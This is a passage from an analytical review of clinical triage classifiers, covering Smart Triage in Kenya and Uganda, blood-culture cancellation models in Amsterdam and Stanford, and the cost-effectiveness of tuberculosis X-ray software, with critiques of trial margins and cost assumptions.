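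At Mbagathi County Hospital, the Kenyan hospital with Smart Triage, this time fell by 98 minutes while the system was running, from 171 to 73. At Kiambu, the Kenyan control hospital, it rose by 50 minutes. Most of the fall at Mbagathi reversed a jump around the launch. The trend there had fallen by 57 minutes, to about 97, before Smart Triage began, and then jumped by 74 minutes around the launch, which came in the December holidays, when the hospital was short-staffed and staff were changing over. The hospital therefore ended up about 24 minutes faster than it had been just before the launch. Over the whole period with Smart Triage, the median was 123 minutes, compared with 115 before.

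In Uganda the time hardly changed, going from 234 to 246 minutes at Jinja and from 222 to 209 at Gulu, the control hospital.

| | Mbagathi before | Mbagathi with Smart Triage | Kiambu (control) before | Kiambu (control) same later period | Jinja before | Jinja with Smart Triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 2,856 | 3,428 | 2,520 | 3,177 | 1,408 | 1,903 |
| Median minutes to intravenous antimicrobials | 115 | 123 | 239 | 261 | 255 | 239 |
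| Received intravenous antimicrobials | 7.6% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 14.1% |
| Admitted | 9.0% | 4.8% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 23.2% | 15.2% |
| Died within seven days | 29 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 4 |

The median time to treatment for all treated children may be a poor measure of triage, which makes some patients wait so that others can be treated sooner. At Jinja, children in the red category got their drugs 42 minutes sooner than before (95% interval 13 to 71), while the time for yellow-category children barely changed. At Mbagathi, red-category children got theirs 18 minutes sooner and yellow-category children 62 minutes later, though both differences could be due to chance. This is roughly what one would expect if staff were following the colours.

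Intravenous antimicrobial use fell by 47% at Mbagathi and 33% at Jinja, and admissions fell by about the same proportions. These reductions are the study's best evidence that Smart Triage saved resources, because neither antimicrobial use nor admissions changed at Kiambu. Children also did not return to hospital more often. But Ansermino and colleagues followed them for only seven days, and they point out that many children in such settings die later than that, perhaps especially those who were not admitted.

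### Why the algorithm cannot take all the credit

Besides the risk score, staff at the two hospitals got training, weekly reports on their own performance, a dashboard showing each child's location and waiting time, and a quality-improvement programme. The hospitals also set aside benches for emergency cases and listed out-of-stock drugs daily, and in Uganda they installed a drug cupboard that staff could open after the pharmacy closed. Any of these changes could speed up treatment. A hospital could have made them all using the colours from a paper triage chart instead of the risk score, but the study did not include such a hospital for comparison.

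Being timed also seems to have changed how staff behaved. The researchers posted timekeepers in the treatment rooms from the start, and before Mbagathi began using Smart Triage, treatment times fell by 57 minutes there and by 133 minutes at Kiambu, the control hospital. Ansermino and colleagues think the data collection caused this. If so, timing staff saved more time at Kiambu than the whole package saved at Mbagathi.

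An interrupted time series fits a trend to the period before a change, extends it forward to estimate what would have happened without the change, and compares the actual results with that estimate. This works if the earlier trend is stable. If the time children wait for drugs after arrival is already falling by an hour over a few months, the analysis is undermined, because the decline can't continue at that rate and the extended line would eventually predict a negative wait.

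The fall in admissions could have other causes too. Mbagathi started out admitting about twice the proportion of children that Kiambu did and finished at the same level. The algorithm may have persuaded doctors to stop admitting children who didn't need to be in hospital. But Mbagathi may also have seen unusually sick children in the first period, which would explain why admissions, drug use and deaths all fell together. Or a green lanyard may have made doctors less willing to admit a child, whatever the child's condition. Ansermino and colleagues can't separate these explanations. A trial would show how much the model adds if it gave every hospital the full package and randomised whether the colours came from the model or from the paper rules.

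The evidence on deaths is weaker still. Deaths were a secondary outcome, and the two hospitals with Smart Triage had only 54 across both periods. The paper describes the fall in Kenya as 25%, apparently because its table swaps the two Kenyan hospitals' baseline percentages. The counts give a fall of 71%, from 29 deaths among 2,856 children to 10 among 3,428. But deaths also fell slightly at Kiambu. Relative to Kiambu, the odds of death at Mbagathi fell by about 60%, with a 95% interval from an 87% fall to a 21% rise. In Uganda, there were 11 deaths before and four after, and the control hospital joined too late to have baseline figures. The Ugandan baseline also began during the first COVID-19 lockdown, which may have kept all but the sickest children at home.

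### What health workers said

Novakowski, Kabajaasi and colleagues (2022), in *Health worker perspectives of Smart Triage*, interviewed 15 staff at Jinja in late 2021. Several described changes in behaviour that the treatment times don't capture. Junior staff felt more confident about calling a senior colleague when they had abnormal vital signs to point to. When the dashboard showed that a child with a red lanyard had gone missing between departments, staff went to look. They also began escorting children with red lanyards instead of giving the mother directions. A pharmacist checked the screen to see whether anyone was waiting for drugs.

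Most of this came from the lanyards and the tracking, but one paediatrician credited the triage app with finding dangerously ill children who did not look ill, which is the score's main purpose.

The interviews also help explain why treatment at Jinja didn't get faster. When a drug ran out, the caregiver had to buy it outside the hospital, sometimes alone and in an unfamiliar town. The triage team worked only until about three in the afternoon, so in the evenings and at weekends clinicians either triaged patients themselves or went back to paper. Oximeters worked poorly on newborns and on cold or restless children, and the extra minutes spent measuring delayed care for emergency cases without an obvious danger sign. Some staff resented the extra work, and others suspected that colleagues who did triage were paid more.

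The children at the back of the queue were also worse off. One clinical officer said, "The one in red will enjoy. The one in green will not enjoy."

All 15 interviewees had received quality-improvement training and attended at least one meeting of the improvement team, so they were probably more favourable than the average staff member. The interviews did not include medical interns, who were on strike, or nursing students.

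### Withholding blood cultures in Amsterdam

Researchers in the Netherlands are testing a classifier that is used to cancel some blood cultures. For a blood culture, a laboratory incubates a blood sample to see whether bacteria grow, which can take up to five days. Emergency doctors order cultures for many patients with signs of infection, but few come back positive. Between 30 and 55% of the positive results are false alarms, usually caused by bacteria from the patient's skin, and these can lead to needless antibiotics and longer hospital stays. Doing fewer cultures could therefore help patients as well as save money.

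Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic stewardship for blood cultures in the emergency department*, built a model that estimates the chance of a true bloodstream infection from age, sex, six vital signs and 18 laboratory tests. Its AUC was 0.81 on held-out patients from the Amsterdam hospital where the team built it, and between 0.75 and 0.80 at three other hospitals, one of them in Boston. The team then ran it silently on 590 emergency patients in Amsterdam, where its AUC was 0.76. Few classifiers in this field have gone through all these stages, and the drop from 0.81 to 0.76 is a fair indication of the loss a careful team can expect.

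If the hospital had cancelled every culture with an estimated risk below 5%, it would have avoided 179 cultures (30%). Of these, 18 gave false alarms and 5 grew a real pathogen, out of 76 pathogens in total. The sensitivity was therefore 93% (95% interval about 86 to 97%). Schinkel and colleagues report this as missing a true infection in 1% of cases, dividing the five misses by all 590 patients. Among the 179 patients whose cultures would have been cancelled, the rate is nearly 3%.

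Some of those misses might have done no harm. The laboratory might have found the same bacteria in a urine sample, or the doctor might have prescribed the right antibiotic anyway. The silent evaluation could not show whether the misses would have caused harm, because every patient still had a culture.

*Appropriate use of blood cultures in the emergency department through machine learning* (van der Zaag, Bhagirath and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of the ABC trial. Doctors order cultures as usual and staff draw the blood. For a randomly chosen half of the patients, the laboratory analyses every sample. For the other half, the study team cancels the analysis if the predicted risk is below 5%. The trial will enrol 7,584 patients, and its main outcome is death within 30 days. The first patient joined in February 2024, and the team expects to complete follow-up in February 2027. There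 are no results yet, and the trial's Clinical Trials Finder entry, which has the same title as the paper, lists it as recruiting.

Cancelling a culture is hard to reverse because the laboratory destroys the sample, and a new sample is less likely to grow anything once the patient has had antibiotics.

### What a non-inferiority margin allows

When an ordinary trial finds no difference between two groups, there may be no difference, or the trial may have been too small to detect one. A trial of 100 patients would almost never detect a difference in deaths, even if the classifier were dangerous. This is a problem for studies of withholding a test, where the hope is that patients who go without it will do about as well as those who get it.

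In a non-inferiority trial, researchers set a margin in advance for how much worse the new approach may be. The approach passes only if the data rule out anything worse than that margin, so a small trial will usually fail because its confidence interval is wide.

The ABC trial has a relative margin of 1.25. About 7.6% of emergency patients who have blood cultures in Amsterdam die within 30 days, so the trial must rule out a death rate above 9.5%. That is 19 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, or 72 in a group of 3,792. The observed increase must be much smaller, because the whole confidence interval must lie below the margin. If 3,033 patients in each group complete the trial, as the sample-size calculation assumes, about 230 will die under usual care. The classifier group could have up to about 18 more deaths and still meet the margin.

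This margin is looser than it seems. If the silent evaluation's figures hold, the model will cancel only about 30% of cultures, and the other 70% of patients in its group will get the same care as the control group. If every extra death occurred among patients with a cancelled culture, an overall rise of 1.9 percentage points would mean a rise of about six points among them. The silent evaluation found five missed infections in 590 patients. Even if every such miss led to a death that would not otherwise have occurred, the overall death rate would rise by only 0.8 points, less than half the margin.

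So the trial could pass even if the model seriously harmed the few patients whose infections it missed. The number of missed infections may be more informative than the main outcome, and the trial can estimate it from the control group, where the laboratory analyses every culture. Halving the permitted increase, to a ratio of 1.125, would require about 21,700 patients before allowing for dropouts, compared with 6,066.

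The team plans a per-protocol analysis, which includes only patients whose care followed the trial protocol. This is a sensible precaution in a non-inferiority trial, because deviations make the two groups more alike and so make it easier to show non-inferiority. For example, if doctors ordered a second culture whenever the first was cancelled, the classifier would look safe without having been tested.

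The trial also excludes patients for whom a missed infection would be especially dangerous, such as those with very few white blood cells or a suspected heart-valve infection. It excludes patients who can't give consent, including those who are confused or unconscious, so the results will provide little evidence about the sickest patients. An independent board will review deaths after 2,850 patients have finished.

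### A stricter threshold at Stanford

In 2024, a global shortage of culture bottles forced hospitals in the United States to ration blood cultures without a classifier. Marshall, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cultryx*, cite a national survey in which affected hospitals cut cultures by 27.4% and detected 15.3% fewer bloodstream infections. A random cut of that size would have missed about 27% of the infections, so doctors rationed better than chance but still missed many.

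Marshall and colleagues trained their own model, Cultryx, on emergency visits to Stanford between 2015 and 2022 and tested it on 15,144 visits from 2024 and 2025. They chose the threshold to reach a target sensitivity of 95%, rather than fixing a risk below which to cancel the culture. They also made a simpler bedside score that staff can add up by hand.

| Tool and setting | Cultures avoided | Infections missed |
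|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam model, 5% risk | 30.3% | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Cultryx, 95% target | 26.2% | 42 (4.0%) |
| Cultryx, 98% target | 12.6% | 14 (1.3%) |
| Bedside score, 90% target | 27.1% | 45 (4.2%) |
| Bedside score, 95% target | 20.8% | 26 (2.4%) |
| Bedside score, 98% target | 16.2% | 17 (1.6%) |

At the 95% setting, Cultryx would have cut cultures by about as much as the bottle shortage did and missed 4% of infections instead of 15%. This comparison favours the model because it assumes that every doctor follows the advice and uses retrospective figures from one medical centre, Stanford. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that a classifier could ration cultures better than hospitals do under pressure.

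The table also shows that the full model and the bedside score avoided about the same share of cultures where they missed about the same number of infections, 42 and 45. Marshall and colleagues overlook this result. They conclude that the full model is better because it saves about 3,200 more bottles at the same target, but the two tools overshot their targets by different amounts. The full model's higher AUC, 0.81 against 0.76, makes no difference at the settings a cautious hospital would use. A hospital without an electronic record system would lose little by using the paper-based bedside score, provided its laboratory could supply the inputs, which include ordinary blood counts and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation.

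### Advice that staff can ignore

Most tools give advice and leave the decision to staff. This is safer than letting the tool cancel a test, but the advice may have no effect.

*Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)* (van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues, 2024) describes the plan for a pilot randomised trial in Maastricht. The trial's classifier, RISKINDEX, predicts death within 31 days from routine blood tests, age and sex. According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), RISKINDEX had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for doctors' answers to questions about how worried they were. Doctors saw the score for 644 of the 1,303 patients. It differed from their expectations about half the time but changed the treatment plan for only one patient.

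One reason is that doctors saw the score after they had assessed the patient and made a preliminary plan, so it could only prompt them to change their minds. The other is that a risk of death doesn't indicate what to do. A doctor who learns that an elderly patient has a 20% chance of dying within a month may already be giving every treatment that could help.

Forty-five patients died in each group, but this doesn't show that the score is safe, because a score that changed one plan in 644 could hardly have harmed anyone. There were also too few deaths to rule out a 50% increase.

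A tool for ambulance dispatchers had more effect. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which staff chose which of several low-priority patients should get the next ambulance. They chose the patient whose vital signs later showed them to be the sickest 68.3% of the time with the tool's risk scores, compared with 62.5% without them. The difference was borderline statistically significant. The chosen patients also got an ambulance after 29 minutes with the scores, compared with 32 minutes without them. The paper estimates that the effect on the odds of choosing correctly would have been about twice as large if dispatchers had always followed the tool.

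This trial is closer than the others to the problem of 20 monitors for 100 patients, because staff had to choose who would receive a fixed supply and could see the score as they chose. The gain of six percentage points was over human judgement, not random allocation.

Emergency nurses in the United States have used a similar tool, which Taylor and colleagues evaluated in three departments of one health system. It predicts the risk of intensive care or death, emergency surgery, and admission, and recommends one of five urgency levels, with reasons, but nurses make the final choice. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026), an economic analysis of the same project, reports that the share of patients in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, while the share in the ambiguous middle level fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The median stay fell by 19 minutes, and the researchers attribute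 about 16 of those minutes to the tool. The departments also saw 9.6% more patients without extra staff or space.

Nurses clearly changed what they did, and the departments probably became more efficient. The increase in visits is harder to credit to the tool, because the study compared 180 days before and after the launch at each site, with no control hospitals, and the earliest "before" period fell in the pandemic winter of 2020–21, when many Americans were avoiding hospitals. The lead author of the economic analysis works for Danaher, a diagnostics company. Moving more than a tenth of all patients into the less urgent levels is safe only if those patients are less ill, and neither the number of visits nor the length of stay measures that.

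Advice seems to work best when it points to one specific action. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (2026), a systematic review, describes a system that flags patients likely to need an ECG within two hours of triage. With it, doctors missed fewer ECGs and detected more treatable rhythm disorders within 48 hours. This is one of the review's few examples of a tool that improved care rather than just predicting an outcome.

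The AI assistant at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi comments on clinicians' decisions during the visit, when they can still change them. A 2025 evaluation covered 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the assistant. Patients' reports of whether they had recovered did not differ significantly. This is encouraging evidence that advice can change practice in a low-resource setting, but the assistant does not ration tests or monitoring, and most patients in primary care recover even when the clinician makes a mistake.

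### What carries over to intensive care in poorer hospitals

The findings about staff behaviour probably transfer best to low-resource settings, since doctors in Vietnam have no more reason than doctors in Maastricht to change a plan because of a risk score. Displaying the probability of severe tetanus beside every bed might change very little. A rule that the next free monitor goes to the unmonitored patient with the highest score, unless the doctor objects, would give staff the score before they decide. The experience in Jinja suggests that even this rule would not help if the ward had no drugs or ventilator for the patient.

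The safety findings transfer much less well to low-resource settings. A Dutch patient with a cancelled culture is still in a hospital with nurses, antibiotics and other tests, and can come back the next day if sent home. Missing an infection is more dangerous where patients live hours away or nobody checks vital signs at night. The Amsterdam model also needs laboratory tests that many LMIC emergency departments, including the one in Gondar, can't run themselves.

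The design of the trial would have to change too. The ABC trial compares the classifier with testing everyone, so its main outcome can show at most that patients are not much worse off (non-inferiority). A hospital with enough culture bottles for only a fifth of its patients cannot test everyone. A trial there should compare the classifier with the way doctors ration the bottles now, using a superiority design to test whether it finds more infections or saves more lives with the same number of bottles. A non-inferiority trial is right only where the classifier would take away something patients currently get, such as close observation on an intensive care unit.

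Researchers who need a non-inferiority trial can't simply copy the Dutch margin. In the African survey of critical illness, 20.7% of patients with critical illness died within a week. At that death rate, a relative margin of 1.25 would allow about five extra deaths per 100 patients, which few doctors would accept. Keeping the Dutch limit of 1.9 extra deaths per 100 would require about 5,600 patients in each group.

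The problem is the opposite for tetanus in Ho Chi Minh City, because the unit treats the disease so well that only about 3% of patients die. A trial with the same relative margin and statistical settings as ABC would therefore need roughly 16,000 patients, or about half a century of admissions. A practical trial there would need a more common outcome than death, such as severe spasms developing on the ward, which affected 43% of the patients who arrived with milder disease. It could also measure how long staff took to notice the spasms and secure the airway.

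## Cost studies and the example of tuberculosis X-rays

Trials can show that a classifier changes what staff do, but a hospital also has to know whether it can afford the change. Economists usually estimate this with a cost-effectiveness model, which follows an imaginary group of patients through care with and without the classifier and adds up the money spent and the health lost each way. The best-documented example in LMICs is tuberculosis triage, in which software reads patients' chest X-rays and only flagged patients get a molecular test for the bacterium's genetic material in sputum.

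### What a cost model counts

The costs of triage include devices, software fees, an internet connection if the software runs on a remote server, and the time staff spend taking the measurement. Triage saves the cost of reference tests for the patients it clears. A cost model also has to include treatment for flagged patients who turn out to be ill, which can cost more than all the testing.

Missed cases enter the model as lost health, usually measured in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Dividing the extra cost of the more expensive option by the DALYs it averts gives a cost per DALY averted, which a health ministry can compare with the most it is willing to pay. The earlier break-even formula is a simpler version of this calculation. It leaves out treatment costs, and the hospital has to supply its own figure for the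 harm of a missed case.

The result of a cost study also depends on whose costs it includes. In *Cost-effectiveness analysis protocol of the Smart Triage program*, Li, Grays and colleagues (2021) planned to add families' medical bills and lost wages to the government's costs, because Ugandan families pay for much of their own care. If a model included only the hospital's budget, costs shifted onto families would appear as savings.

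### Accuracy in Karachi, Lesotho and South Africa

The software scores each X-ray for abnormalities that suggest tuberculosis, on a scale of 0 to 100 or 0 to 1 (Scott, 2025). In 2014, WHO set targets of at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for any tuberculosis triage test.

Menon and Koura (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control*, review the main accuracy studies. In Karachi, researchers compared two products, qXR and CAD4TB, with sputum culture in 2,370 adults with symptoms, almost none of whom had HIV. Both had a sensitivity of 0.93, and specificity was 0.75 for qXR and 0.69 for CAD4TB. Menon and Koura write that both met the WHO target, although CAD4TB's specificity is just short of it.

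*Evaluation of C-reactive protein and computer-aided analysis* reports a study at health facilities in Lesotho and South Africa that was a harder test for the software, because 48% of the 1,392 patients had HIV. A newer version of CAD4TB had a specificity of 68.2% at a sensitivity of 90%, about as good as an expert radiologist. The main cheap alternative, a blood test for C-reactive protein, had a specificity of 38.2% at the same sensitivity. The study's design avoided verification bias because every participant gave sputum for molecular testing and culture, whatever the software's score.

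The tuberculosis studies are much larger than the tetanus and dengue ones, and they tested finished products on new patients. They show hospitals what good evidence for a triage classifier looks like.

### How accurate and how cheap

van’t Hoog, Cobelens and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Triage Test Characteristics to Improve the Cost-Effectiveness of the Xpert MTB/RIF*, asked what a triage test would have to achieve before anyone had a good one. They modelled 10,000 people with possible tuberculosis in each of Uganda, India and South Africa. In the Ugandan group, 959 had the disease, and testing everyone with Xpert, a molecular test, cost about $195,000.

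Suppose a triage test costs $5, has a specificity of 75% and flags everyone whom Xpert would detect. It flags about 3,200 of the 10,000 people. The clinic pays for 10,000 triage tests and 3,200 Xpert tests, which cost about $19 each, and its bill falls by 42% to about $112,000. The saving was 34% in India and 39% in South Africa. When van't Hoog and colleagues included the cost of treatment, the savings fell to 23% in Uganda, 16% in India and 11% in South Africa.

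Lowering the sensitivity to 95% barely changes the cost of testing, but treatment costs in Uganda fall by a further $3,600 because 17 fewer people with tuberculosis get treated. A clinic looking only at its budget would see this as a small extra saving, so a model has to include lost health as well.

In Uganda, giving everyone Xpert instead of using this imperfect triage test first costs $491 for each extra DALY averted. Van't Hoog and colleagues used a threshold of $487, Uganda's yearly economic output per person, so the money triage saved was worth almost exactly as much as the health it lost. In India and South Africa, which are richer, the same comparison favoured testing everyone.

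The threshold is open to dispute because output per person is a poor measure of what else a health ministry could buy with the money. A later estimate, based on what Uganda's existing health spending achieves, puts the threshold at about $174 per DALY. The two figures are in dollars from ten years apart, but at any threshold near $174, the triage test with 95% sensitivity is clearly better value than testing everyone. Even a triage test with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity is about equal in value to testing everyone, since avoiding its misses by testing everyone also costs $174 per DALY.

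Prevalence matters as much as accuracy. The Ugandan model assumed that 5% of the people tested had smear-positive tuberculosis, the form visible under a microscope. If only 2% had it, finding the cases missed by the test with 95% sensitivity would cost $1,292 per DALY, which makes triage much more attractive. If 15% had it, finding the cases missed by the less sensitive test would cost only $57 per DALY, so the clinic should test everyone.

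In *Triage of Persons With Tuberculosis Symptoms Using Artificial Intelligence–Based Chest Radiograph Interpretation* (2021), Nsengiyumva, Hussain and colleagues modelled the software itself for symptomatic patients in Karachi. Triage cut costs by 19% compared with starting with a microscope test and by 37% compared with starting with a molecular test, and it averted 3–4% more DALYs. The cost saving agrees well with the 2013 model. The health gain over molecular testing is harder to attribute to triage alone, because triage cannot find cases that the molecular test would miss if everyone received it. Another assumption must produce the gain, perhaps that doctors treat some patients based on the X-ray.

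Other models are also favourable. *The rise of artificial intelligence reading of chest X-rays*, a 2023 review, cites savings of 40–80% where 1–10% of the people screened have tuberculosis. But most of these models multiply the number of tests avoided by the price of a test, using different inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Caliman-Sturdza, Gheorghita and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Care*, describe the economic evidence as promising but mostly modelled. Including an X-ray in triage also seems to matter. Rahman, Langley and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the impact of chest X-ray and alternative triage approaches*, used data from Porto Alegre in Brazil and predicted no significant benefit from most kinds of triage without one.

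However, a randomised trial in Malawi, also described in the 2023 review, found no economic benefit. Adults who came to a clinic with a cough were offered HIV testing, and the software was used to select who got an Xpert test. They started tuberculosis treatment sooner, and fewer were left with undiagnosed or untreated HIV. Because the package combined the software with HIV testing, the trial can't show how much of the health gain came from the software.

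### New targets and cheaper tests

WHO has since replaced the target these studies aimed at. Its *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) changes the term from "triage" to "screening" and sets minimum accuracy for three kinds of test.

| Kind of test | Minimum sensitivity | Minimum specificity | Maximum price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate enough to use alone | 90% | 80% | $3 |
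| Sensitive, followed by another screening test | 90% | 60% | $2 |
| Specific, for places that other tests don't reach | 60% | 98% | $2 |

The new standard requires higher specificity because WHO wanted tests that could screen whole communities, where tuberculosis is rarer. It wanted about 5% of the people sent for a molecular test to have the disease. In a community where 1% have it, about 3% of those referred by a test that only just met the 2014 target would have tuberculosis, compared with a little over 4% for a test at the new minimum. The Karachi products and the one in Lesotho and South Africa were not specific enough to use alone under the new standard, but all of them could serve as one of two screening steps.

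A bigger change is that WHO now says people with signs or symptoms of tuberculosis should go straight to a diagnostic test. The patients in Karachi, Lesotho and South Africa all had symptoms, so the best accuracy studies and the cost model for Karachi describe a use that WHO no longer favours where molecular tests are available. WHO's guidelines still include its older recommendation, which allows the software for both screening and triage in people aged 15 and over, but this recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence. In June 2025 WHO approved six products for screening this age group, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025).

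Molecular tests have also become cheaper. WHO (2026) recommends new portable ones that cost less than half as much as many existing tests. Think Global Health's *Sustaining tuberculosis innovations to counter foreign aid cuts* puts the price of one at $3.60. The 2013 model assumed $9.98 for an Xpert cartridge, and $14 in India or $19 in Uganda for the whole test, including labour and equipment. If only the cartridge price changed, to $3.60, the saving from the $5 triage test would fall from 34% to about 4% in India and from 42% to about 29% in Uganda. If the triage test also cost only $3, the most WHO now wants one to cost, the saving in India would be about 31%.

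So software that was clearly worth buying at 2013 prices may not be worth buying now, even though it reads X-rays better than it did. Hospitals that can't get enough molecular tests at any price still have to decide whom to test first, so the earlier argument about constrained capacity applies to them. Something similar is likely with monitors. If cheap wearable sensors became good enough to monitor every tetanus patient, wards would have little reason to ration monitoring with a classifier.

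### Thresholds and hospital patients

As with the Epic sepsis model, a clinic cannot copy a threshold from elsewhere. A South African comparison of 12 products, which Caliman-Sturdza and colleagues summarise, found large differences. The best had AUCs near 0.9, and some kept a sensitivity above 90% over a wide range of thresholds, while for others the choice of threshold mattered more. Performance was worse in older people, people with HIV and people who had had tuberculosis before. In people with previous tuberculosis, this is because healed tuberculosis leaves scars that look abnormal on an X-ray.

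Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities*, tested Google's software on 1,978 adults in a population where tuberculosis and HIV are common. They used one threshold set for high sensitivity and another meant to match radiologists. A 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, helps programmes set their own thresholds.

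The number of tests saved varies accordingly. *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding*, a 2026 review, cites retrospective studies in which the software cut Xpert use by more than 60% while keeping sensitivity above 90%. In a Cambodian programme that screened people over 55 and others at high risk, the software detected 95% of cases but cut laboratory testing by only 15%. That programme worked in communities, and I would not expect the software to cut testing by more on a ward of sick patients.

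The most relevant result for hospitals comes from *Accuracy of digital chest x-ray analysis with artificial intelligence software* (Biewer, Tzelios and colleagues, 2024), which tested qXR on patients admitted to a large hospital in Lima. Sensitivity remained high at 0.91, but specificity was 0.32, compared with 0.75 in Karachi. The software flagged about two-thirds of the patients who did not have tuberculosis, probably because many of them had other diseases that show up on a chest X-ray. The D-dimer test was also less specific among inpatients, as was the Oxford COVID-19 model in Vietnamese intensive care.

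### Why a miss costs more in intensive care

Much of the good result in the tuberculosis models comes from second visits. In the 2013 model, patients whom the triage test wrongly clears come back after three months, unless they have died or recovered. A triage test with 95% sensitivity would at first miss up to 46 of the 912 Ugandan patients whom the Xpert programme finds, but the final number found is only 17 lower. If none of the 46 came back, the health loss would be nearly three times as large, and avoiding it by testing everyone with Xpert would cost roughly $180 per DALY instead of $491.

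A patient missed in intensive care cannot wait three months for a second visit. A tetanus patient whose spasms stop their breathing needs help within minutes, which depends on a nurse noticing. A correction that arrives a day late may be useless, so a model of an intensive care unit would need an estimate of how many hours pass before staff spot each missed case, which no tuberculosis model provides.

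When prevalence is higher, missed cases make up a larger share of cleared patients. With the accuracy found in Karachi, that share would rise from about one in 100 in the Ugandan model to about one in 12 on a ward where half the patients are severely ill.

### What Smart Triage cost in Uganda

Of the triage models in LMIC hospitals discussed so far, Smart Triage, a system for sick children, has the most detailed cost study. In *Cost-effectiveness analysis of Smart Triage, a data-driven pediatric sepsis triage platform*, Li, Tagoola and colleagues (2023) estimated that the programme at Jinja cost about $1,370 a year, or five cents for each of 28,000 children. Families and the government together saved about $1,320 per 1,000 children, and the modelled gain was 86 years of life per 1,000 children. That is a saving of about $15 for each year of life gained.

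Nearly all of the saving went to families, through lower medical bills and fewer lost wages. The government recovered about $45 in care costs for every $50 it spent on the programme, so it roughly broke even. The uncertainty range for the total per 1,000 children runs from a saving of $4,735 to an extra cost of $445.

The five-cent figure probably leaves out substantial costs. Li and colleagues excluded research costs, and the wages they mention are a one-off fee for technical set-up. If a health worker spent five minutes triaging each child, 28,000 children would take about 2,300 hours a year, more than one full-time job.

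The benefits are also less certain than the price. The programme aimed to treat more children with sepsis within an hour, but the share treated that quickly was 0.7% both before and after. Li and colleagues attribute the programme's cost-effectiveness mainly to the fall in admissions, and they acknowledge that the pandemic may explain part of that fall. Smart Triage still looked cost-effective when they assumed that it had caused only half of the fall.

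The model also uses the cost of treating pneumonia in place of the cost of treating sepsis, for which Uganda had no figures, and relies on evidence from rich countries for how much early treatment reduces deaths. Both are reasonable stopgaps and are stated openly in the protocol.

### An American estimate of what a triage tool is worth

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, the 2026 economic analysis of the American nurse-triage tool, estimates the most a hospital could pay per visit without losing money. For a tool that makes an emergency department 5% more efficient, the maximum is $66.02, $8.00 or $4.69, depending on the assumptions.

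The $66.02 applies to a department with more patients than it can see. It is based on 70% of costs, such as the building and the minimum staff, staying the same however many patients come, so most of the payment for each extra patient is profit. If each extra visit instead costs as much as an average one, the figure drops to $4.69. The $8.00 applies to a department with no patients waiting, where the tool saves money only if managers cut overtime and agency staff, and it is based on cuts in proportion to the time saved.

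The analysis inferred costs from the hospitals' revenue, assuming a 5.8% profit margin before the tool arrived, instead of measuring them. The lead author works for Danaher, and the listed affiliations also include Radiometer, which makes blood-testing equipment. These ties are a reason to be cautious about the claim that traditional methods "substantially underestimate" the value of such tools, though they don't make the arithmetic wrong, and the team has published the model for others to use.

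The larger figure should not be applied to a public hospital in a poor country. The American departments earned about $1,700 per visit. A hospital on a fixed government budget earns little or nothing from an extra patient and has to provide the drugs and supplies. An understaffed department like Gondar's also has no spare staff time to cut.

### Savings that disappear

The tuberculosis figures show how this can eliminate a saving. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive, 100 of whom have tuberculosis. The X-ray and software cost $5 per patient. The molecular test costs $14, with $10 for the cartridge and $4 for staff and equipment, which is close to the Indian figures in the 2013 model. The table compares qXR's accuracy in Karachi with its accuracy among inpatients in Lima, assuming the molecular test is perfectly accurate.

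| | Karachi accuracy | Lima accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 318 | 703 |
| Molecular tests avoided | 682 | 297 |
| Net saving if each avoided test saves $14 | $4,548 | –$842 |
| Net saving if each avoided test saves only the cartridge | $1,820 | –$2,030 |
| Cases found if the laboratory can run only 400 tests | 93 | 52 |

With the accuracy measured in Karachi, triage saves about a third of the $14,000 that testing everyone would cost. But the hospital still pays for the laboratory technician and the machine when 682 fewer samples arrive. Unless it gives them other work, it saves only the cost of the cartridges, which cuts the saving by 60%.

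With Lima's accuracy, the hospital loses money either way. If it can run only 400 tests, 303 flagged patients don't get one, and about 39 of them have tuberculosis. Testing 400 patients at random would find 40 cases, so the hospital spends $5,000 to find 12 more, or about $420 for each. With Karachi's accuracy, it would find 53 more than random testing, at about $94 each.

Monitors are an extreme case of the same problem because a ward has already paid for them, so using one fewer saves almost nothing. Taking a monitor off a patient with mild tetanus is worthwhile only if a sicker patient gets it and a nurse is free to respond to its alarm.

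## How missed cases can be caught

On the ward where 50 of 100 tetanus patients are severe, the classifier wrongly clears nine of the severe cases. Nurses check these nine less often, so they notice and treat a spasm or a falling oxygen level later. The "cleared" label may also make staff less suspicious than they would be of a patient nobody had scored. A hospital can add safeguards, but nearly all of them use monitors, tests or staff time that the classifier was supposed to save.

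### Missed scans at the back of the queue

The clearest measurements of the delay come from radiology. Some hospitals use software that moves suspicious scans to the front of the radiologist's list. This pushes back every other scan, including those the software wrongly labels as normal.

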